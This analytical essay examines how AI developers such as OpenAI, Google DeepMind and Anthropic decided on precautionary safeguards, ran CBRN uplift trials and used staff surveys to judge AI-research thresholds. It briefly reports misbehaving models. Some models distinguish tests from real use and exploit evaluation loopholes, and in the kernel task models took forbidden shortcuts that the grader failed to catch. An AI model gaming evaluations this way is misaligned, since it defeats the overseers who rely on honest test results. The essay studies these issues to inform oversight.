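Astra also shows how safeguards can become more burdensome. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring all of the model's tool use for unauthorised behaviour takes significant computing power. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and warned users that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to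 cybersecurity. When safeguards are this burdensome, "we cannot rule it out" is a weaker reason to activate them than it was for ChatGPT agent, and by the time of Astra's release OpenAI no longer needed to rely on it.

### Google DeepMind's alert and its withdrawal

Google DeepMind made its decision on 1 August 2025, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT agent. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several hypotheses in parallel, differed enough from Gemini 2.5 Pro that the company ran its full set of tests. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge of some stages of some CBRN scenarios to reach the early-warning alert threshold. The company needed to study the model further to determine whether it had reached the Critical Capability Level itself.

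Deep Think outscored Google's previous best model on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry. Its answers to open-ended questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Experts found that it gave uplift at some stages of some routes to harm, but Google pointed out that a real attempt would require restricted materials and specialised skills and could easily fail.

Google's policy required only a response plan after an alert, but the company added safeguards before it had finished its assessment. These included measures to block dangerous answers, several layers of monitoring for serious misuse, limits on abusive accounts and red-teaming of the safeguards. The security of the model's weights already met the standard for this Critical Capability Level, so the security half of the protection required no new work. As at OpenAI, earlier preparation had made precautionary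 safeguards easier to adopt.

In November, Google withdrew the finding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explained that the company had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think was at the Critical Capability Level, but that further analysis had confirmed it was not. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer model, did not even reach the alert threshold. Google still kept the CBRN safeguards on as a precaution.

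It is hard to tell how much of this change came from new evidence, because Google had also redefined the level. In August, the level still concerned a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it described help for actors with low to medium resources that would result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) had sharpened its definitions in September to identify the threats that most needed strict measures, and considered the new version better calibrated to real harm.

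Gemini 3 Pro's test scores do not explain its lower rating. It scored higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning molecular cloning, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. Google relied mainly on expert judgment. Red-teamers found that the model saved time by summarising public information, but its answers usually lacked the detail or novelty an attacker would need. Outside testers found minimal and sometimes negative benefit for people with less technical training. Google also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial with novices, though the trial used an older Gemini model. Google's conclusion may well be correct, but a reader cannot tell how much of the lower rating is due to this evidence and how much to the new definition.

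The same report describes a rule similar to Anthropic's burden of proof. When Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, it classifies the model as having reached that level and applies the corresponding safeguards. The assessment includes a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and threat models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for cybersecurity, followed by Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it too, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record of Google's document. Google placed all four below the Critical Capability Level and kept the alert and safeguards in place. Meanwhile, the test began to saturate. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard exercises in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November. Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on a harder set of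 13 exercises, and it solved none. Because four models in a row have set off the alert, it is of little use as a warning about the next one, so Google has to depend on the harder exercises and on its experts.

Google assessed CBRN risk for Gemini 4 Argon, its leading model of October 2026, against both the Critical Capability Level and a Tracked Capability Level, a type of level Google DeepMind had added in April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although the model was automating some parts of it. Google also evaluated the safeguards separately from the model's abilities, testing how much CBRN and cyber misuse they covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks.

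### Precaution elsewhere in the industry

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed precautionary releases among the main developments of the previous year. More than 100 independent experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, guided the report. Several companies had released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report also describes a wider "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. It found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This makes low scores less reassuring and strengthens the case for precaution.

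Some developers released strong models without publishing any comparable finding. In Google's comparison for the launch of Deep Think, xAI's Grok 4 outscored o3 on all four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming and general expert knowledge. None of them measured help with weapons, but the result suggests that Grok 4 was broadly as capable as o3, which OpenAI considered close to High. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports safeguards that make the model refuse requests likely to lower the barriers to CBRN or cyber weapons. xAI based these safeguards on the type of request, not on a finding about what the model could do.

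For other companies, there is better public evidence of missing tests than of missing safeguards. Like Ho and Berg's review, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed no biology tests for some developers. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the companies without published tests, and they also release the weights of many of their models, so users can try to train away the models' refusals.

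According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta instead cited a refusal rate, claiming that its Muse Spark model refused 98 per cent of requests related to biological weapons. A high refusal rate is useful, but it leaves *p* unknown and may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would give a 64 per cent chance of at least one answer.

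OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that some organisations would not take the same precautions. *H* shrinks where attackers can switch to those organisations' models, and expensive safeguards may then be worthwhile only if other developers adopt them too.

### Weak measurement, blocked scientists and permanent safeguards

A developer can use the rule to excuse weak measurement. If it calls its classification precautionary, it does not have to admit that the model is dangerous or specify what result would have shown it to be safe. OpenAI's argument from accumulated small gains is open to this criticism because it could have applied equally well to the model before ChatGPT agent or the one after.

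In the companies' defence, they had no precise measurement, and waiting for one would have meant releasing the models without the safeguards. OpenAI also published the results that pointed towards safety, including the protocol questions on which the agent trailed the experts. Google continued its assessment and changed its conclusion. This is a good defence of the decision to act, but incentives are still a problem afterwards, because once the safeguards are on, a more precise test of the same threshold is worth paying for only if the company might turn them off. Neglecting such tests becomes harmful at the next threshold, where the safeguards are more expensive and a rough estimate is no longer enough.

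Precautionary safeguards also restrict legitimate scientists. OpenAI decided that, by default, its models would give the public high-level explanations of dual-use subjects such as virology, immunology and genetic engineering, but withhold step-by-step instructions and detailed help with failed experiments, which working biologists may want. Even an accurate filter will block far more scientists than attackers, because attackers are so rare. If 100,000 people use a model for biology and 10 of them intend harm, a filter that stops 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everyone else would stop 9 attackers and about 1,000 legitimate users.

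Google DeepMind reported one sign that precautionary safeguards can make a model less useful. Deep Think did 9.9 per cent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated measure of following instructions while remaining safe, and it sometimes refused harmless requests. The measure covers safety rules in general, so the CBRN safeguards may account for little of the difference.

Developers can reduce the burden by giving trusted users more access. OpenAI planned to offer its most helpful biology models to vetted institutions, and later limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers before expanding access for defenders. Google runs a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. These arrangements suit a university laboratory or a security company better than a student or an independent researcher, who may find it harder to prove their purpose. A company may also underestimate *C*,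 because it can measure its spending on monitors more easily than the experiments its users abandoned.

Another risk is that precautionary safeguards become permanent. Anthropic called its use of ASL-3 provisional but kept it, and OpenAI continued to treat new models as High. Google's reassessment of Deep Think is the clearest withdrawal of a precautionary finding, but the company still kept its safeguards for the next model. The rule can justify keeping safeguards after such a reassessment. If new evidence lowers the chance of danger from 10 per cent to 2, safeguards that impose a loss of 1 unit to prevent a loss of 100 are still worthwhile, and the next model may be more capable.

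But the same calculation makes it easy for developers never to check whether the cost is still 1. A company that removed its safeguards too early could share the blame for a catastrophe, while one that keeps them too long mostly causes delays that outsiders never hear about. Developers could counter this bias by setting a review date and stating in advance what evidence would lead them to relax the safeguards. Google came closest to doing this when it announced in August 2025 that Deep Think needed further study and published an answer in November, but it changed the definition of the threshold in between.

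## Why human trials did not settle the question

The thresholds for biological weapons concern how much a model helps people, and uplift trials measure that help directly. The trials also show whether users know what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. Developers relied more on these trials as their automated tests saturated. Anthropic based its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4 mainly on uplift trials and expert red-teaming.

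Human trials take far more work than question sets. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory, with 153 participants over eight weeks. A METR (2026) essay by one of the trial's co-authors put its cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. People who could run such a trial were scarcer than money, and this one took a team of four more than a year. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model until it saturates.

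Human trials also require secrecy, because participants need a model without its usual safeguards and detailed results might help an attacker. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised publication of the study by Hong and colleagues. For state weapons programmes, Anthropic wrote that restrictions on access to information limited its understanding of who the attackers would be and which abilities they would need. Even a precise trial result would therefore be hard to translate into a level of risk.

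### Experts planning how to reconstruct a virus

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic described a trial in which people with doctorate-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the model. Deloitte designed the trial and the grading rubric. Anthropic had preregistered two results it would treat as an important signal of increasing capability: an uplift of more than 2, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the assisted group. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

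Opus 4.5 came close to the uplift threshold of 2 and somewhat less close to the threshold for critical failures. The assisted group averaged a score of 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's, and 5.8 critical failures. These figures imply a control average of about 0.339, and an average of 0.334 would have brought the uplift to 2. Anthropic later disclosed that the control group had eleven members, so the uplift would have reached 2 if one of them had scored about six percentage points lower. Anthropic concluded that the model was below CBRN-4 but acknowledged that the rule-out was less clear than it would have liked.

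This result is hard to compare with earlier ones because the time limit changed. Participants in the Claude Opus 4 round had two days. With the model's help, they averaged a score of 0.498 and 8.36 critical failures. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days, and the control group's average score also rose, from an implied 0.27 or so to about 0.34. Anthropic therefore compared each assisted group with the control group from its own round, which gave an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4. Opus 4.5's uplift would have been about 2.4 if measured against the older control group.

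The correction is sensible, but it assumes that extra time raises assisted and unassisted scores in the same proportion. People with a model might gain more from two extra days, because they can check its work for mistakes, or less, because they finish early. Anthropic did not adjust the count of critical failures for time, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 8.36 to 5.8 came from the better model.

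In February 2026, the group assisted by Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the Opus 4.5 group had. It had three days, scored 0.52 and averaged 6.6 critical failures. Anthropic now reported 0.61 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, slightly different from the figures it had published in November. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on most of the automated CBRN-4 tests, so its lower score more likely reflects chance or the shorter deadline than weaker ability in biology. The deadline may explain little, because participants in both rounds had 16 hours to do the work. Chance is a serious possibility because each assisted group had ten people.

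Anthropic also lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, so an assisted group would have to make far fewer mistakes to cause concern. It said that, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles to turning a written protocol into laboratory work.

| Model | Time limit | Average critical failures | Below the old line of 4.5 | Below the new line of 1.8 |
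|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 | No | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.8 (later given as 5.6) | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 | No | No |
| Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 | Yes | No |

The new line made no difference for Opus 4.6, but Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed the old one in April 2026. There is a good argument for the change, since a protocol with four critical failures does not work. But Anthropic had chosen the old line as a sign of growing capability, and replaced it one model after a near miss. The practical consequences were small, because by April Anthropic was using the trial to assess help with known weapons and already applied the safeguards for that threshold.

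A second trial tested whether Opus 4.6 could help experts with more original work. Anthropic gave twenty molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours to write reports on novel biological workflows. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, and the groups using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. The graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. Like the virology trial, this one assessed only written work.

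### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the paper, had proposed a large trial of this kind in 2024.

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

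Five tasks using harmless materials modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

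Five people in the internet group and four in the group with models completed all three. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better, and the ranges are 95 per cent intervals.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
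| All three core tasks, pooled estimate | n/a | n/a | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. It succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. If the models made no difference, chance would produce an advantage at least as large as the one in that task about 6 per cent of the time. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the figure was 2.5 per cent, which meets the usual standard for statistical significance. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction would raise that figure to 10 per cent.

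Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. The researchers then pooled evidence from all five tasks and estimated a probability of about 86 per cent that models help with a typical task. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would have been.

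### What the null result excludes

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of novices would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17 per cent.

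The trial measured the absolute success rate much more precisely than the models' effect on it. Four of 77 novices succeeded, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 13 per cent, far below the 40 per cent in the plan. Novices like these, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks, rarely completed the sequence. It remains unclear whether the models left their small chance of success unchanged, doubled it or reduced it.

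The upper limit of 2.62 is not comparable to the uplift of 2.8 that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its trial of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's figure was a ratio of marks for written plans, while this one is a ratio of people who succeeded at laboratory work.

Participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the trial is relevant to Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3. Its results make a large practical benefit to novices seem less likely than the written trial had suggested. But Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, nine months before Hong and colleagues published. The trial also provides little evidence about the much stronger models released since. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week.

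The results also depend on how well people used the models. Participants with access averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image, although models can examine photographs of a failed experiment. It is unclear whether better use would have helped, since neither heavier use nor more images predicted success in growing cells. METR warned that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, and that people may learn to use a model better, or build better tools around it, in the months after its release. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

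The trial differed from a real attempt in other ways, so it could overstate or understate the real danger. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the tasks and not requiring participants to join the steps into one continuous process. But participants could not study outside the sessions, and an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

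### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Experts disagree about how far a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Anthropic reported that the experts it surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought its importance as a barrier might be overstated. If lacking it stops most novices and a model cannot teach it, high scores on written tests are weak evidence of danger. But if tacit knowledge matters less than many biologists think, written knowledge from a model could be enough for a novice to succeed.

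Anthropic's own laboratory pilot in 2024 supported the second view. It found no sign of uplift among its eight participants, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the procedures were fairly basic.

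The larger trial produced evidence for both sides. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task expected to be difficult because people normally learn sterile technique and how to assess cells by eye from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices can learn some of these skills by watching others. The ratings also support the view that text is a poor way to teach them. Hong and colleagues thought demonstration might convey such skills better than a written conversation.

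Participants faced a different obstacle when assembling DNA, because models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. A more accurate model might avoid these errors of knowledge and analysis without teaching anyone manual skill, so the low completion rate is weak evidence that tacit knowledge was the main barrier. Participants also had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so some may have run out of time.

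Experts had expected novices to do better. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey that Parry, Williams and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute. The 77 respondents, who included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), predicted the result before they knew it.

| Group | Internet only | With models |
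|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, although the comparison is imprecise because there were only 17 virologists. They would have given much lower estimates if they had believed that almost every novice would fail for lack of hands-on skill. Their familiarity with the work may have led them to underestimate how hard it is for a beginner.

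The result changed opinions about risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a large outbreak, accidentally or deliberately, in 2028. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and 30 did not change their estimate. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25 per cent succeeded with models and 5 per cent without, the forecasters raised their median only to 0.7 per cent. They treated laboratory skill as one of several parts of the risk, so even a clear trial result would have left much of their disagreement in place.

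### Trials in a fast release cycle

According to METR, companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the novices in Hong and colleagues' study were still in the laboratory, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time they published. Anthropic's written trials were much shorter but still did not fit easily into the schedule. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it ran them on earlier versions and used automated tests to check that the released models were about as capable, so the trials depended partly on the tests they are supposed to replace.

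METR proposed running large trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. When decision-makers need constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models appear. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap. But the plan works only if the risk in the months between trials is tolerable and a company can tighten its safeguards after an unwelcome result, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights. METR therefore urged companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

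Testing a model without human participants is faster. Anthropic had Mythos Preview write the virology protocol by itself five times, with additional tools. These protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the average of 4.3 for the twelve people who had the model's help, and scored in the upper half of that group's range. If this agreement holds for other models, developers could estimate expert performance without recruiting anyone. However, such runs would not show whether a novice can follow the protocol or recognise its mistakes.

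Newer exercises address the problem of unskilled users by pairing each biologist with someone experienced in using language models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported one in which six such pairs had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Using Claude Mythos 5, two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign of progress towards CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons. The exercise was too small to show that the specialists had no advantage. If all six pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

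A repeat with Mythos 5.1 in September gave a less striking result. The two specialist pairs narrowly outscored the three generalist pairs on average, but Anthropic reported that the graders could not reliably tell their submissions apart. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists could largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, although specialists were better at noticing small technical problems. It also said it might skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results were unlikely to change its risk assessment.

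Neither exercise included pairs working without a model, so neither measured uplift directly. For Mythos 5, the graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. For Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

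## Staff surveys in place of test scores

A developer can ask its own staff how much a model helps with AI research, without recruiting novices or equipping a laboratory, because they do such research every day and use the model for it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed most of the tests it had written to rule out the entry-level researcher threshold, the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company, and it was relying mainly on staff opinions to decide whether a model had reached that threshold.

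Anthropic worries that models able to do AI research by themselves could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk no longer work. It also treats this ability as an early sign of what models could do in other fields. The threshold is higher than a "checkpoint" for doing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and lower than a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic expected to need much stronger safeguards for that highest level, but had not yet worked them out in detail.

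### Three models and one set of tests

In May 2025, tests could still rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the entry-level researcher threshold. The model had saturated the test of finding near-duplicate lines in a file, with 15 successes in 46 runs, but that test applied only to the checkpoint below the threshold. Anthropic reported that the model fell well short on most of the harder tests.

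The harder tests came in two suites. In the first, a model has to improve machine-learning code, for example by speeding up a kernel, a small piece of code that an AI system runs repeatedly. The second consists of scaled-down research projects, some based on past work at Anthropic. The company reasoned that a model unable to do most of the second suite would not meet its expectations of a junior researcher. It set the cutoff at 0.6, low enough to be confident that a model scoring below it had not reached the threshold. A higher score would call for closer scrutiny.

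| Test | Line | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, best run | 100-fold | 73-fold | 252-fold | 427-fold |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4-fold | 3-fold | 17-fold | 34-fold |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases passed | 90% | 9% | 69% | 66% |
| Second suite, overall score | 0.6 | 0.355 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Fixing hard bugs in real software (a checkpoint test) | 50% | 40% | 47% | 47% |

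Opus 4 scored lower on the second suite than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had reached 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. Better prompts might have raised Opus 4's score, though probably not to 0.6.

Six months later there was no such margin. Claude Opus 4.5 made the kernel 252 times faster, while Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to make it 200 times faster. On the second suite, the model scored 0.004 above the threshold.

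Claude Opus 4.6 then achieved a 427-fold speed-up, well beyond the 300-fold that Anthropic thought would take an expert 40 hours. It used an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. Its best result with the standard scaffold was 190-fold. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the complex part of the compiler task, which Anthropic also rated at 40 hours of human work, and remained far below the threshold.

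Some high scores on other versions of the kernel task were spurious. Those versions forbade certain shortcuts, but recent models often took them anyway after the scaffold prompted them to look for further improvements, and the automatic grader did not reject the results. Anthropic stopped relying on those versions. The version in the table has no such restrictions.

After Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered most of the tests saturated and decided to discontinue the first suite. The model had passed most of the tests for the higher threshold but was still just below the cutoff for fixing hard bugs, a test for the lower checkpoint. The cutoffs evidently did not rank the abilities in the order Anthropic had intended.

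### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued that a model could pass these tests and still be unable to do a researcher's job. The tests cover short tasks that a junior researcher might face on any given day, whereas the job requires competence over weeks and months. Anthropic expected Opus 4.5 to investigate problems, communicate and collaborate less well than a junior colleague, and to lose its way over several weeks of self-directed work. It predicted that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, and would then be limited by longer projects and cooperation with people.

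This is consistent with the logic of a rule-out test, and Anthropic also had some direct evidence. It reviewed how its staff were using Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks, though it did not say how many, that the model had failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Employees reported that the model lacked "taste" in choosing simple solutions, had trouble changing its plans in response to new information, and lost track of large codebases. But several thought it had enough raw ability for the job, and with some human help it had sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day.

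But if only weeks of collaborative work can reveal the ability, no quick test will show when a model acquires it. Anthropic said it might build longer tasks. It also thought measuring models' effect on its own research could be cheaper than writing a representative set of tasks, and eventually more accurate.

Scaffolding makes it even harder to judge how far a model is from the threshold. Most of the employees who assessed Opus 4.5 would have given up the model before Claude Code, the software they used it through, which means that much of the benefit came from the tools. Anthropic can improve its tools without training a new model, and the kernel result shows that a better scaffold can more than double a score. The company wrote that Opus 4.6 was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and that the case for ruling out the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model.

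Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, more confidently described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate research and development in key fields, and rated the risk from such automation as very low. Automating whole fields of research is harder than automating one junior job, but Anthropic supported its claim mainly with the same survey of 16 employees.

### Three surveys

Anthropic had been asking its staff about this threshold since Opus 4, when the survey was only a supplement to the tests.

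| | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4 | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of jobs |
| Said the model could replace a junior researcher | 0 | 0 | 5 at first; 0 after follow-up, according to Anthropic |
| Productivity gain, median | Not published | 100% | 100% |
| Productivity gain, mean | Not published | 220% | 152% |
| Line for ruling out the threshold | Fewer than half say yes, and median productivity less than triples | Same | None |

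For the first two surveys, participants spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work and took notes. Most of those who assessed Opus 4.5 were among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Two of them, with significant caveats, called the model a nearly complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, but neither thought it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic surveyed a broader group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do. The change of group probably explains why the average reported gain fell even though the model had improved, and it means the figures do not show a trend.

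The old line was permissive, since it would have allowed seven of the 16 respondents to say that the model could replace a junior researcher. Few people would call an ability ruled out if that many researchers believed a model had it. Opus 4.6 would have met this line even on the first set of answers, since only five said yes and a median gain of 100 per cent means that productivity doubled. For the third survey, Anthropic dropped the line and said only that it would expect many positive answers, across most or all of its research areas, for a model that had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz wondered how many positive answers it would have taken to force a different decision.

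Even a unanimous "no" from so few people leaves considerable uncertainty about what the rest of the staff think. If 17 per cent of all technical staff would have said yes, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about one time in 20. With a sample of four, the number of researchers who assessed Opus 4, the chance would be about the same even if 53 per cent would have said yes. Anthropic did not choose its respondents at random, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

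### What METR found in the survey

In spring 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

METR's most serious objection to the questionnaire was about the answer choices. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought replacement almost impossible had to choose the same answer as one who gave it a 45 per cent chance.

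Anthropic would have reported that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could replace a junior researcher, whether they had all put the chance at 1 per cent or at 40 per cent. Mowshowitz called the survey's question the wrong one for this reason. He argued that even a 10 per cent chance should have led Anthropic to treat the model as over the threshold, because its policy required it to rule the ability out, not just find it unlikely. The 10 per cent figure is his judgment, since the policy never put a number on "sufficiently far" below a threshold. But no reasonable reading of those words would let a company ignore a 40 per cent chance, which the survey could not rule out.

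METR also thought the survey's framing might have encouraged low estimates. The title referred to "ASL 4", the safeguards level that Anthropic associated with this threshold, and the company told employees in the opening lines that their answers would be a main input into ruling it in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Respondents could easily infer which answer the company expected, though METR rated the framing a minor issue and did not object to stating the survey's purpose.

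The follow-up interviews raise a related problem. Eleven respondents initially said that replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Some of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

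It was reasonable to check answers that seemed inconsistent, but Anthropic did not report checking whether any of the eleven had misunderstood the question in the other direction. A follow-up limited to the worrying answers can only lower the count. Employees may also feel more pressure when talking to a colleague than when filling in a form. Mowshowitz suspected that the conversations amounted to reminding people how important it was not to say yes. METR, which had seen summaries of them, found no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and treated this as a minor issue too.

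One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a "no". The company then reported in its public documents that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary, that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 per cent and one did not answer directly. The missing answer hardly changes the estimate, but it makes the claim of unanimity false, and readers could not tell this from the published figures.

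METR (2026) published its review in two versions, one on the report as Anthropic first wrote it and one that anticipated corrections. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey question had. METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or ask for redactions.

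### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic privately provided some of the additional evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and details of how employees were using it. METR found this material meaningfully reassuring, so Anthropic had a stronger case than the one it published. METR still needed evidence from outside the company, so it drew on its own time-horizon estimates for Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models, and on early results from another test, MirrorCode. It also noted that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

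The lack of such reports is a useful check, because many more people had tried the model by then than had answered the survey. But nobody has this evidence when a company is deciding whether to release a model, so Anthropic could not have cited it in February. It never becomes available for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR also questioned whether the survey covered the right danger. If models did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people chose the direction of research, AI progress could accelerate enormously even though nobody's job was fully automated. METR was uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought the assumption was probably right, but the whole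 section depended on it.

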